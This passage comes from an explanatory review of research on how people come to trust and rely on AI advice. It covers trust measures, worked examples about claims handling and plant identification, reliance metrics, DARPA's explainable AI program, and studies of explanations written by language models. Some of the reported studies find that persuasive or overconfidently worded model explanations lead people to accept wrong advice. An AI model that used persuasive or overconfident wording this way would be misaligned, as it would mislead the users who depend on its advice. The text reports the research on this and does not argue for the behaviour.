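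Someone who predicts a system's behavior well doesn't necessarily understand it. Hoffman and colleagues cite a study in which people who drew better diagrams of a system were not better at predicting it. In another, people controlled a simulated industrial process well with a limited or even mistaken understanding of it. Predicting a system's behavior also differs from trusting it. A user may correctly predict that a program will misread every handwritten receipt, which gives her good reason not to rely on it for those.

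Researchers can learn more about people's reasoning by asking them to think aloud as they work, questioning them during the task, or interviewing them afterwards with a video replay. A pharmacist might say that she rejected a warning because the program had confused two drugs with similar names, a reason that no rating or click would have recorded. But transcripts take a long time to analyze, the results depend heavily on the interviewer's skill, and people often overestimate how well they understand complicated systems.

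One series of experiments combined prediction with interviews. Participants watched replays of a strategy game between two software agents. The researchers paused the replay after every few decisions and asked what an agent would do next. Later they asked what it had done and why. Because people understand a system better after explaining it to themselves, answering these questions after every block may help participants learn faster than ordinary users would. Hoffman and colleagues note that a representative group of 10 to 12 participants is enough for such tasks, so researchers don't need to interview everyone.

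### Signals from the body

Physiological measures could track trust from moment to moment without asking people questions. Eye tracking, which has the best support, is based on the idea that people look less often at a machine they trust. In *Keep Your Scanners Peeled*, 35 people in a driving simulator worked on a visually demanding task while the car drove itself, and their gaze was consistently related to the trust they reported. The method needs a situation where looking at the machine means looking away from something else, and even then people may glance at the machine out of curiosity rather than distrust.

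Researchers use sweating and heart rate to measure trust because both respond to stress, on the theory that people are calmer with a machine they trust. But sweating also increases with pleasant excitement and hard mental work. Kohn and colleagues advise against using either as a main measure of trust and doubt that either will ever be more than moderately related to it. Recordings of brain activity can show a person's surprise when a machine makes an error, but they require special equipment and training, and Kohn and colleagues consider them too experimental for routine studies.

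*In the Rough* (Tenhundfeld, Forsyth and colleagues, 2024) applied several trust measures to passengers in a self-driving golf cart and found little or no agreement among them. The measures may have captured different things, such as an attitude, a decision and a state of alarm, or some may have measured trust badly. Researchers therefore need to decide beforehand what each measure should detect and how quickly it should respond.

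### Does asking about trust change it?

A pharmacist who has to rate a program every few minutes may start looking for its faults or repeat her last rating to seem consistent. Answering also takes effort. Kohn and colleagues cite a study in which repeatedly giving people a six-item workload questionnaire raised their workload by 18%. Since busy people tend to accept more advice, a long trust scale could conceivably increase reliance without changing trust.

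Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning trust in AI research*, tested whether filling in a trust questionnaire affects what people do next. They asked 149 people to judge patterns in pictures with advice from an AI system. Participants filled in a short or a long trust scale, either before the first block of pictures or before the second. Neither the scale's timing nor its length detectably changed how often they agreed with the AI or how long they took. Trust and reliance were again only weakly related, and people's reliance matched the reliability the researchers had told them to expect.

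This is somewhat reassuring about a single questionnaire. With about 75 people in each group, the experiment would probably have detected a difference of half a standard deviation but could easily have missed a smaller one. It also tested the effect on behavior, and trust could have changed without affecting behavior. An earlier check by Hoffman and colleagues found no significant effect of repeated ratings, but it involved only eight volunteers, who rated their satisfaction with explanations rather than their trust.

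There seems to be no direct evidence on whether answering a dozen short questions in one session changes people's trust. To test this, researchers can question one group throughout the session and another only at the end. If the two groups finish with similar trust, the earlier questions probably had no lasting effect, although a temporary one might have faded.

### A study with 60 cases

Researchers have tracked trust while a machine's performance changed. In *The More You Know*, Kraus and colleagues (2019) measured trust repeatedly during simulated automated drives, in which the system malfunctioned for some participants. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues gave people automated advice on identifying the dominant color in a display and changed the reliability of the advice over 300 trials. To test whether people learn where a machine fails, researchers also need a machine that does badly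 on one recognizable kind of case.

Suppose the machine is a program that names wild plants from photographs. Each participant works through 60 photographs in four blocks of 15. For each one, she sees the program's answer and either accepts it or spends half a minute looking the plant up in a field guide. She earns money for correct names but has limited time, so she loses money by accepting a wrong answer and wastes time by checking a correct one. She then learns the correct name whether or not she checked, so people who distrust the program see as much of its record as people who trust it.

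The first 30 photographs show mature plants, and the program names 27 of them correctly. From the third block on, two of every five photographs show seedlings. The program names 16 of the 18 remaining mature plants correctly but only 3 of the 12 seedlings. The researchers control this difference in accuracy, so they know how trustworthy the program is, as Miller requires.

After every fifth case, the participant answers a short probe, 12 in all. She sees two new photographs, one of a mature plant and one of a seedling, without the program's answers, and rates from 0 to 100 how confident she is that the program would name each correctly. The probes include seedlings from the start so that the questions don't change at the same time as the task. She also fills in the full trust scale after cases 30 and 60, each time after the probe. The first scale gives a baseline just before seedlings appear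 among the cases, and the second shows whether her broader attitude has changed.

The table gives invented averages for three possible results. In each cell, the first number is for mature plants and the second for seedlings.

| Result | Confidence after case 30 | Confidence after case 45 | Confidence after case 60 | Answers accepted unchecked in block four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 88 / 80 | 86 / 48 | 88 / 25 | 8 of 9 / 1 of 6 |
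| General loss of trust | 88 / 80 | 70 / 64 | 64 / 61 | 5 of 9 / 3 of 6 |
| No learning | 88 / 80 | 87 / 79 | 86 / 78 | 8 of 9 / 5 of 6 |

People who learn keep trusting the program with mature plants and stop trusting it with seedlings. If people lose trust in the program generally, both ratings fall, and they waste time checking mature plants, which the program nearly always gets right. People who don't learn keep accepting wrong names for seedlings.

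A single question about trust in the program could not distinguish the first two results. If participants averaged their confidence across the kinds of plant, weighted by how often each appeared in the second half, both groups would answer 63. Scores on the full scale could also fall in both groups.

Ratings and behavior might also disagree. A participant who rates seedlings at 25 but accepts most of the program's names for them may know that the program is weak on seedlings but be short of time. Another might rate seedlings at 78 but reject most of the names. She may know enough botany to spot individual mistakes without having noticed that they all involve seedlings. Interviewing 10 to 12 participants after the final scale, with a replay of their session, would help test these explanations.

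The design needs two comparison groups. One sees only mature plants, which shows whether ratings fall because people get tired or bored. The other sees the seedlings but answers no probes. If its final scale scores and its acceptance of answers match those of the main group, the probes probably had little effect.

The results would be more informative about groups than about individuals. Someone who decided whether to accept each seedling name by flipping a coin would accept one or none of six about 11% of the time, and could be mistaken for someone who had learned. More seedlings would make individual results clearer but would also make the program's weakness easier to notice.

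The probes also show how quickly people learn. A gap between the two ratings after case 35 would mean that two seedlings had been enough, while a gap that appeared only after case 60 would mean that people had needed up to 12. Walker, Forster and colleagues argue in *Trust in automated vehicles* that researchers should not measure drivers' experience by distance alone. Counting cases has the same weakness, because a participant who has finished 30 photographs in this study has not yet seen how the program performs on seedlings.

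## If trust keeps changing, what counts as relying on a machine appropriately?

The example of the plant-naming program showed that a fall in trust can be an improvement, and that steady trust can mean someone has failed to notice a problem. Researchers who track trust over time therefore need a standard of appropriate reliance to judge whether trust should have changed, but they disagree about what that standard should be.

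### What should designers aim for?

Lee and See want a person's trust to match what the machine can do. For this to happen, users need to know how well the machine performs, how it works and why its designers built it, which Lee and See call performance, process and purpose. Knowing one of these helps a user guess the others. For example, a user who knows that designers built a plant identification program for full-grown shrubs can expect errors with seedlings before seeing any.

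Hoffman and colleagues argue in *Measures for explainable AI* that calibration is a misleading metaphor because it assumes that trust is a single state that develops toward one stable, ideal value. That assumption doesn't fit Ana, the bookkeeper whose trust in her receipt software was justified for some tasks but not for others. Hoffman and colleagues instead want users to know when and why to rely on a system, when not to, and when to rely on it only with caution. Users learn this from experience, especially from hard cases at the edge of the system's competence envelope, the range of tasks and conditions in which it performs well.

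This objection, like Hoffman's 2013 complaint about models of trust, is only partly fair to Lee and See, who allow the right level of trust to differ between parts of a machine and from one moment to the next. Hoffman hasn't consistently rejected calibration either. In his 2013 essay on active exploration for trusting, he still sought to promote it. In practice, the two accounts differ in emphasis. Matching trust to capability is a clear goal when somebody knows the capability, as experimenters usually do. When nobody does, users have to keep finding out what the machine can do, and Hoffman says more about how they can.

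Erin Chiou, a human factors researcher at Arizona State University, and John Lee, See's co-author, argued in 2021 that designers should support the process of trusting by making machines responsive, instead of aiming to calibrate trust. Responsivity is a machine's ability to anticipate and give useful responses as situations and goals vary. In *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Chiou (2024) describes Lee and See's working concept of trust as narrower and suited to supervisory control, where a person watches over an automated system and decides when to rely on it. She expects the concept to explain less when people and machines depend on each other's decisions, their goals may conflict and the situation keeps changing.

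Suppose a head nurse uses a program that drafts the staff schedule. Under supervisory control, she decides whether this week's draft is good enough to accept. But she knows that two of her nurses have just quarreled and that a third is about to ask for leave. She may care less about how often the program's drafts are right than about whether it can take these facts into account and warn her when they make her own plan unworkable.

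Chiou calls this broader view a hypothesis and says the two concepts can coexist, although she also writes that the narrower one can advance the field no further. Coexistence seems the better conclusion, because the nurse still has to decide whether to accept tonight's draft, and she can decide wrongly no matter how responsive the program is.

### Why matching the average is not enough

Hugo handles damage claims for an insurance company, and a program recommends whether to pay each claim. In a batch of 100 claims, 80 are routine and 20 are unusual. The program is right on 90% of the routine claims and 50% of the unusual ones, while Hugo alone is right on 75% of both kinds. The table shows how many claims he can expect to get right.

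| How Hugo uses the program | Routine claims (of 80) | Unusual claims (of 20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| He ignores it | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| He always follows it | 72 | 10 | 82 |
| He follows it on a random 82% of claims | 70 | 11 | 81 |
| He follows it only on routine claims | 72 | 15 | 87 |

If Hugo expects the program to be right 82% of the time, his overall trust matches its overall capability, but he still has to decide when to follow it. He might follow it on 82% of claims, but he would do slightly better by following it every time, because it is more accurate than he is on average. To get 87% of claims right, he has to expect the program to be right on 90% of routine claims and 50% of unusual ones. His trust would still match its capability, but separately for each kind of claim.

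Hugo also needs an accurate idea of his own ability. If he were right on only 40% of unusual claims, he should follow the program on those too, even though it does no better than chance. A person can be justified in having little trust in a machine and still do better by following its advice than by relying on their own judgment.

An overall level of trust also goes out of date more easily. Suppose a storm brings in a batch of 50 routine and 50 unusual claims. The program is now right on 70% of them, so always following it is worse than ignoring it, even though the program hasn't changed. Someone who had learned to trust it at 82% would have to relearn how much to trust it, while someone who had learned to trust it only on routine claims could carry on as before and get 82 or 83 of the 100 claims right.

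Even the best policy leaves errors. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes systematic errors, which people can learn to recognize, from random errors, which have no identifiable pattern. The program's weakness on unusual claims is systematic. If its eight errors on routine claims are random, Hugo can't avoid them without also rejecting good advice. A common definition of appropriate reliance is following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. If Hugo's errors are unrelated to the program's, either he or the program, or both, will be right on 95 or 96 of the 100 claims. To meet this definition, he would have to get all of those right, which he could do only if he already knew the answers.

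### Counting good and bad changes of mind

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance on AI advice and found little agreement on how to measure it. Ten used what the paper calls the traditional view, which considers only whether people's final decisions followed correct advice and departed from wrong advice. If Hugo and the program both wrongly want to pay a claim, this method counts his decision as over-reliance, even though he would have made the same mistake alone. Two other experiments examined whether the technology's influence on people's decisions was helpful or harmful.

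The other ten used a method from Schemmer and colleagues. As in Yang and colleagues' memory experiment, participants answer both before and after they see the advice. The researchers set aside cases where the advice merely confirms the first answer, and calculate two ratios from the rest:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected by following right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

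relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

A person with a score of 1 on both ratios would change her mind exactly when she should. Schemmer and colleagues don't expect anyone to manage this, because random errors come without warning. They therefore say that reliance is appropriate if a person with the AI's advice does better than either the person or the AI would alone. This is a strange standard when a machine is nearly perfect. They cite an earlier paper by Wang and colleagues, which considers automation that is right 99% of the time and a person who is right 50% of the time. Wang and colleagues judged that she should always rely on the automation. She would then only match the machine's 99%, so her reliance would not be appropriate by the newer definition.

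Either ratio is easy to misread on its own. Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. In the group that received advice without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. The researchers read the first figure as severe under-reliance and the second as a good ability to recognize wrong advice. But when people had the right answer and received wrong advice, they gave up their answer 28.1% of the time. They therefore accepted wrong advice almost as often as right advice (29.6%), which suggests that they could hardly tell the two apart and mostly stuck with their first answers.

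That may have been sensible. The AI was right on 86% of reviews in general, but the researchers picked the 16 reviews so that it was right on only half of them. These participants were right on 55.5% by themselves, so anyone who couldn't tell good advice from bad would have done best to ignore it. The participants also got no feedback after two practice reviews, so they had little chance to learn when the AI could help.

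A related problem is that a score combining responses to right and wrong advice can rise even when people get no better at overriding wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for example, explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but people overrode wrong advice no more often.

Ratios for a whole session can also hide change. Suppose two of Hugo's colleagues, Iris and Jonas, each disagree with the program 15 times in each half of the month.

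| | First half | Second half | Whole month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris: follows right advice after an error | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 14 of 20 |
| Iris: keeps a right answer against wrong advice | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 10 |
| Jonas: follows right advice after an error | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 14 of 20 |
| Jonas: keeps a right answer against wrong advice | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 10 |

Their monthly figures are identical, but only Iris's manager should be worried about next month. Iris follows the program in 6 of 15 disagreements in the first half of the month and 14 of 15 in the second, so she has nearly stopped using her own judgment. Her accuracy doesn't reveal this, because she is right in 9 of the 15 disagreements in each half. Jonas follows the program in 10 of 15 disagreements in both halves, but his correct answers rise from 5 to 13 because he has learned which advice to reject.

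Raees and Papangelis report that most studies use fixed measures and that researchers have rarely looked at how reliance develops over time. Dividing a session into blocks is simple in principle, but it requires many cases where the user and the program disagree. Iris's alarming fall from 4 to 0 rests on only five claims in each half. Because a good program and a competent user agree most of the time, an experiment might need hundreds of cases to show such a change reliably in one person.

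### The wrong rate or the wrong cases?

A person can rely on a machine too often, too rarely, or on the wrong occasions. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to separate these mistakes. (This Guo is not the co-author of the Beta model of trust.) It defines a person's reliance level as the share of her disagreements with the AI in which she ends up choosing its answer. It then compares her with an imaginary decision-maker who knows how likely she and the AI are to be right in each situation, and always picks the answer more likely to be right.

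If Hugo's errors are unrelated to the program's, the two will disagree on about 34 of his original 100 claims. Of these, 24 are routine, and the program is right on 18 of them. The other 10 are unusual, and Hugo is right on 7 or 8. An ideal decision-maker would therefore follow the program in the routine disagreements and Hugo in the unusual ones. This makes the appropriate reliance level 24 out of 34, or 71%, and gives correct decisions on 87 of the 100 claims.

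This ideal policy scores 88% for relative AI reliance and 56% for relative self-reliance on Schemmer's ratios. A researcher who saw only the 56% might conclude that Hugo accepts wrong advice too easily, even though he could not do better without new information.

Guo and colleagues calculate two losses:

reliance loss = (*R* − *M*) / (*R* − *A*)

discrimination loss = (*M* − *B*) / (*R* − *A*)

Here *R* is the ideal decision-maker's score, and *B* is the person's actual score. *M* is the best score possible at the person's reliance level, achieved by following the AI on the most suitable cases. *A* is the higher of the scores that the person and the AI would each get alone. For Hugo's batch, *R* is 87 and *A* is 82, so each loss is measured in units of five correct decisions.

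Suppose Hugo always follows the program. He gets 82 right, so his reliance loss is 5/5, or 1. His discrimination loss is zero because 82 is the best possible score for someone who always follows the program. Now suppose he follows it in 24 of the 34 disagreements, which is the right number, but picks them at random. He gets 80 right. His reliance loss is zero and his discrimination loss is 7/5, or 1.4.

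By the usual definitions, this second version of Hugo seems to rely on the program both too little and too much. He does worse than the program alone, which suggests too little reliance, but he makes nine or ten errors by accepting wrong advice and only six by rejecting right advice, which suggests too much. Guo and colleagues point to similar contradictions in published studies. Persuading Hugo to trust the program more could gain him at most two correct decisions, if he then followed it every time, while showing him that it fails on unusual claims could gain him seven.

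They also measure losses by what the decisions are worth. If unusual claims involve ten times as much money, following the program when Hugo shouldn't costs more than the number of errors suggests. If he and the program were equally poor at some kind of claim, it would not matter whether he followed the program or his own judgment, so no level of reliance would be too high or too low.

Guo and colleagues applied their method to an experiment in which Bansal and colleagues had people answer law school admission questions with help from an AI of similar ability. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations hadn't helped further because people relied too much on the AI. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, but this lowered their performance only slightly.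 Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

The size of that loss is less certain. Nearly every case in such data is unique, so nobody can observe how often the AI is right in that exact situation. The main calculation inflates the discrimination loss because it assumes the ideal decision-maker knew the recorded outcomes, which is like expecting Hugo to get 95 or 96 claims right instead of 87. Guo and colleagues checked their conclusions with a method that groups similar cases, and the conclusions held.

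Like Schemmer's ratios, the method needs the person's own answer, and asking for it may affect how people rely on the AI. In another reanalysis, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again, and those who gave their own judgment before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss. Their discrimination loss was slightly higher, so answering first seems to have improved how often they followed the AI but not when they followed it. The method can't show whether someone who follows wrong advice has misjudged the AI or herself. It also allows only a choice between two answers, which leaves out the cautious reliance that Hoffman and colleagues describe, such as accepting a recommendation for now and calling the customer to check.

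For trust that is still developing, a bigger difficulty is that the ideal decision-maker knows the odds from the beginning, while a new user has to discover them. If Hugo spends his first week working out every claim himself to see where the program goes wrong, he will make fewer correct decisions than he could have. The method will count the difference as a loss, even though what he learns may be worth it. It would be fairer to judge that week against what a sensible person could have learned by then. Researchers could do this by measuring both losses in successive blocks of cases and checking whether the discrimination loss shrinks as evidence accumulates.

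### Telling pilots how sure the machine is

Hugo can recognize an unusual claim when he reads it. In other work, only the machine may have signs that a task is beyond its ability. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether passing these signs on to the user helps. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving flight simulator, using a neural-network decision aid that helped them detect and handle ice forming on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half also saw the aid's current confidence in its own ability, updated as they flew.

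The pilots with the changing information had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response wasn't working. The reversals are the most interesting result for the view of trusting as a process, because these pilots revised a decision while they could still change its outcome. But the study also supports Lee and See, since trust that matched the aid more closely was associated with safer flying.

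Such a display can help only if the machine's confidence falls when its accuracy does. If Hugo's program reported 90% confidence in every recommendation, it would encourage him to follow it even on claims where he should not. Later results are less encouraging. Raees and Papangelis list showing an AI's uncertainty as an intervention that had no effect on appropriate reliance, though they cite only one study for this. Nearly all the experiments they reviewed used people without expertise in the task, who may have been less able than flight instructors to act on a warning that the machine was unsure.

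### Can researchers test responsivity?

The pilots' task was well defined, and better information helped them do it. In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Lee (Jessica Lee, not John Lee) argue that information won't be enough where work is complex and goals compete, because people may still face hard choices, or have so many options that they hand decisions to the machine out of fatigue. They favor a relational view, which treats the person and the machine together as the smallest unit worth studying. They acknowledge the criticism that this view is too abstract to test or to guide design, and respond by turning responsivity into something evaluators can score.

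They and their colleagues on a project for the US Department of Defense listed 15 issues that could affect an operator's trust in a machine and grouped them under five draft criteria. The examples in the table are not theirs.

| Criterion | What the machine should do | Example from Hugo's office |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Have the resources for the task, and report in good time when it lacks them | The program warns that it can't assess a claim without photographs. |
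| Human-centered | Anticipate the user's needs and catch signals that he misses | It points out a policy exclusion that Hugo often overlooks. |
| Collaboration | Make clear who does what, and take the initiative when appropriate | It drafts letters for routine claims and leaves unusual ones to Hugo. |
| Contextualization | Keep track of its surroundings and of changes in its own capabilities | After a storm, it warns that the new claims differ from those it handles well. |
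| Prioritization | Put shared goals before the user's own when they conflict | Hugo wants to clear his desk by five, but it holds back a claim that needs an inspection. |

To check these criteria, Chiou and Lee searched research databases, found 2,981 articles and selected 315 for full review. They report substantial support for all five criteria and no sign of anything missing, although support was much easier to find for some of the underlying items, such as the importance of feedback, than for others. They still have to turn the criteria into a scoring guide and test it on people.

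The literature check is a weak test, because evidence that each quality matters somewhere doesn't show that the five belong together or that people rely more appropriately on a machine that has more of them. The last criterion also raises the question of whose trust a machine deserves, which accuracy measures don't address. A program that puts the company's goals before Hugo's may deserve the company's trust more than his. Chiou and Lee have military teams in mind, where a commander's goals take priority over one member's, but a customer using a shop's chatbot might reasonably object to the same arrangement.

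The relational view becomes testable once the criteria have scores. Researchers could give claims clerks two versions of a program that are equally accurate but differ in responsivity, and change the mix of claims partway through. If Chiou is right, clerks with the more responsive version should adapt sooner and follow wrong advice less often after the change. If those clerks only rate the program more highly and give in to it more often, as Iris did, responsivity has increased their trust without making their reliance more appropriate.

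## Do explanations help people learn when to rely on an AI system?

If Hugo's claims program had given reasons for its recommendations, he might have learned sooner that it was weak on unusual claims. Researchers in explainable AI, who design systems that explain themselves, hope for this kind of benefit. In 2017 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, began a four-year program on such systems.

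### What DARPA expected

DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), set the goal of helping users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems, which meant more than increasing their trust. One of its imagined users was an intelligence analyst whose software recommends activity to investigate. The analyst has to notice when the software raises a false alarm, which happens often, and when its accuracy drifts. Another was a test operator who tries out an autonomous vehicle and must decide how to use it on later missions. Early AI systems reasoned in logical steps that people could more or less read. Systems that learn from data performed much better but were harder to explain.

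Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, used a diagram to show how they expected explanations to help users. In it, the user of an ordinary system asks "When can I trust you?", while the user of an explainable one can say "I know when to trust you". Eleven teams built explainable systems, and a twelfth, from Hoffman's institute in Florida, studied the psychology of explanation.

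In the model proposed by Hoffman's team, a good explanation satisfies the user and improves her mental model, which is her understanding of the system. A better mental model then leads to better performance and appropriate trust. Any of these steps can fail. People can feel satisfied with an explanation they have misunderstood, and someone who understands a system in general may still miss a particular error. In *Measures for explainable AI*, Hoffman and colleagues called an early version of their model deficient as psychology and wrote that one explanation is rarely enough to make sense of a system.

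### Explanation as exploration

Hoffman and colleagues argued in 2018 that whether a statement explains anything depends on what the user already knows and wants to do. Someone who wants to avoid a system's failures needs different information from someone who wants to know why it gave a particular answer. They wrote that trusting an explainable system "will always be exploratory". The user checks the reasons for an output, learns when a recommendation will look right but be wrong, and finds warning signs to use when time is short. In his 2019 slides, *Conceptual Model and Measurement Issues for Explainable AI*, Hoffman added that explainable systems must help users identify boundary conditions, and complained that most of them concentrated on explaining single outputs.

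Hoffman and colleagues give an example of a user whose trust in an image classifier rises, collapses and recovers. Suppose this user is Kira, a park ranger whose program names the animals in photographs from automatic cameras. She is skeptical at first. With each answer, the program marks the parts of the photograph that affected the answer most, and for badgers it marks the striped face. Kira recognizes badgers the same way, so she starts accepting the program's answers. Hoffman and colleagues would call this justified trust, although she has only seen explanations for ordinary photographs.

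Then the program reports a badger at an empty campsite, and the mark is on a striped towel. No human would make this mistake. Kira stops believing the program about any animal, including the deer it has always named correctly. Hoffman and colleagues call this unjustified mistrust, which seems a little harsh. Kira has just learned that the program doesn't recognize badgers the way she does, and she can't yet know how many of its other answers have the same problem. Her mistrust becomes unjustified if she keeps it without looking further.

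She tests the program on 60 old photographs: 20 of striped objects, 20 of badgers and 20 of other animals. It reports badgers in 13 of the pictures of striped objects, but it correctly identifies 19 of the badgers and 18 of the other animals. From then on, she checks every badger reported near a campsite and accepts most other answers.

The mark on the towel helped Kira because it suggested what to test. Without it, she might have blamed the light, the camera or the tents. But Hoffman warns in his slides that such pictures do not show what a machine "pays attention to", and only the test with other striped objects established the weakness. The earlier marks on badgers' faces had made her more willing to accept the program's answers but had not shown her where it would fail.

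According to Hoffman and colleagues, an explanation can also discourage people from exploring if it contains too much detail, makes them feel ignorant, or comes from a system that doesn't let them ask questions. People become curious when they notice a gap in their understanding, so a neat explanation that hides the gap would probably discourage them too.

### What experiments had found by 2024

DARPA's teams tested their systems on about 12,700 people, and Turek's DARPA presentation, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, lists the main lessons. Users preferred systems that gave explanations, but the explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough that they needed help. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases. The last finding supports Hoffman's view, but the slides give no figures for it.

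In experiments by Bansal and colleagues (2021), however, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. The participants classified reviews as positive or negative and answered law school admission questions.

One response was to make people think before seeing the AI's advice or its reasons. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had 199 people choose which ingredients to replace in meals to reduce carbohydrates. Some had to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing an explanation, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

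In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) asked when checking an AI's answer is worth the effort. Across five experiments, 731 people worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check. In an easy maze, people could find the exit themselves, so an explanation saved them little effort. These results also fit DARPA's finding about hard tasks.

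Reviews that combined many experiments found that explanations had little benefit on average. A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues found that explanations often did not improve people's decisions compared with showing them the AI's prediction alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone, and that explanations made no significant difference. Because these results are averages, some explanations could still be useful even if others are not.

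Most of these were laboratory experiments, but some evidence from workplaces was discouraging too. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) ran a field experiment at a large fashion company, comparing a model that employees could interpret with one they could not. They gave their conclusion in the title, *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*.

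### Explanations written by language models

Most explanations in the early experiments were highlighted words, lists of important factors or marked images, but language models can write a fluent paragraph in support of almost any answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes three qualities of an explanation. Plausibility is how coherent and understandable people find it, faithfulness is how well it matches the way the model reached its answer, and utility is how much it helps users achieve their goals. An explanation can be very plausible and still be unfaithful or useless.

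Recent studies suggest that language models' explanations do best on plausibility. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), people compared two ways of explaining why a program had labeled a review as fake. They preferred a language model's written explanation to highlighted words on all six qualities they rated, including satisfaction and understandability. These ratings don't show whether the written explanations helped anyone identify a fake review.

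*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) measured the decisions of 320 people. Participants read a series of short descriptions. Half predicted whether a student would pass a class, and the other half predicted whether a person earned more than a certain income. For each case, they saw a prediction from GPT-4o, a language model that newer ones have since overtaken. Depending on their group, they saw the prediction alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. They learned the correct answer after each of 20 cases.

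The explanations did not detectably change how often people were right, but people who saw neutral explanations followed the model significantly more often than those who saw only its predictions. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that a substantial part of this increase came from cases where the model was wrong. Of the 80 people who saw only predictions, 24 were right more often than the model, compared with 25 of the 80 who saw neutral explanations and 18 and 19 in the two groups that saw persuasive ones. Chance could explain the drop, but these results show no sign that a more persuasive explanation helps.

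Explanations can raise people's accuracy without helping them tell right advice from wrong, so measuring accuracy alone can be misleading. Suppose each case has two possible answers, a model is right in 70% of cases, and explanations make people 5 percentage points more likely to accept its advice, whether it is right or wrong. Accepting more right advice raises their accuracy by 3.5 points and accepting more wrong advice lowers it by 1.5, for a net gain of 2 points. Marusich and colleagues avoided this problem by also looking at right and wrong advice separately.

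The explanations in this experiment gave people little they could use to check the model's predictions. They drew on facts participants could see for themselves, how many hours a student studied and how many classes she had missed, and couldn't confirm whether she had passed. The main analyses also average over the 20 cases, so they don't show whether people got better at spotting wrong predictions over time.

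A field experiment seems to have had a similar result. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025) describes the experiment, in which 72 experts and 156 volunteer screeners evaluated 48 proposals in a competition on global health equity. Some screeners worked alone, others saw GPT-4's recommendations, and a third group also saw its reasons. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a trade press article, reports later results from what appears to be the same experiment. The recommendations alone improved decisions. Adding reasons made evaluators more likely to follow the AI, even when it was wrong, without improving their decisions.

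### Do people notice bad reasoning?

Many language models write out reasoning steps, known as a chain of thought, before answering. A reader could in principle check each step and reject an answer that depends on a faulty one. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people do this. Each of 800 online workers saw one picture with a short story, a model's reasoning about whether the behavior was morally acceptable, and its verdict. In some versions of the reasoning, the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

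| Reasoning | Said it contained an error | Average agreement | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error added | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People noticed most contradictions and invented details, and trusted the system less in those conditions, so the explanations helped them recognize some bad reasoning. They noticed missing steps much less often. About 39% reported an error when a step was missing, but about 16% reported one when the reasoning was sound, so some of the 39% were presumably guessing. Park and colleagues also found that missing steps were the most common error in reasoning that models produced without tampering. The researchers asked everyone directly whether there was an error, so people reading for their own purposes might notice even fewer errors.

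People who agreed with a verdict were less likely to report an error in the reasoning. Park and colleagues suggest that people who like the conclusion don't look closely at how the model reached it. Finding an error could also make people less willing to agree. Both probably happen, but asking each participant about a single case can't separate the two effects.

The researchers also varied how confident the reasoning sounded by using words such as "might" or "definitely". Confident wording reduced the odds that people would report an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. For example, if half of readers would report an error in the neutral version, about 38% would report it in the confident one. Readers' agreement and trust hardly changed, so a trust scale would not have detected this effect.

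In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), bilingual people read answers in English and in another language. They relied on confidently worded answers between 55% and 79% of the time, depending on the language. Combining these rates with how often GPT-4o was overconfident gives an estimated overreliance risk of 7% to 12%. Marusich and colleagues report that Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people tend to overestimate a language model's accuracy when it explains its answer.

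As with the confidence display in McGuirl and Sarter's flight simulator, the word "definitely" in a language model's answer helps readers only if the model uses it more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

### Explanations over several days

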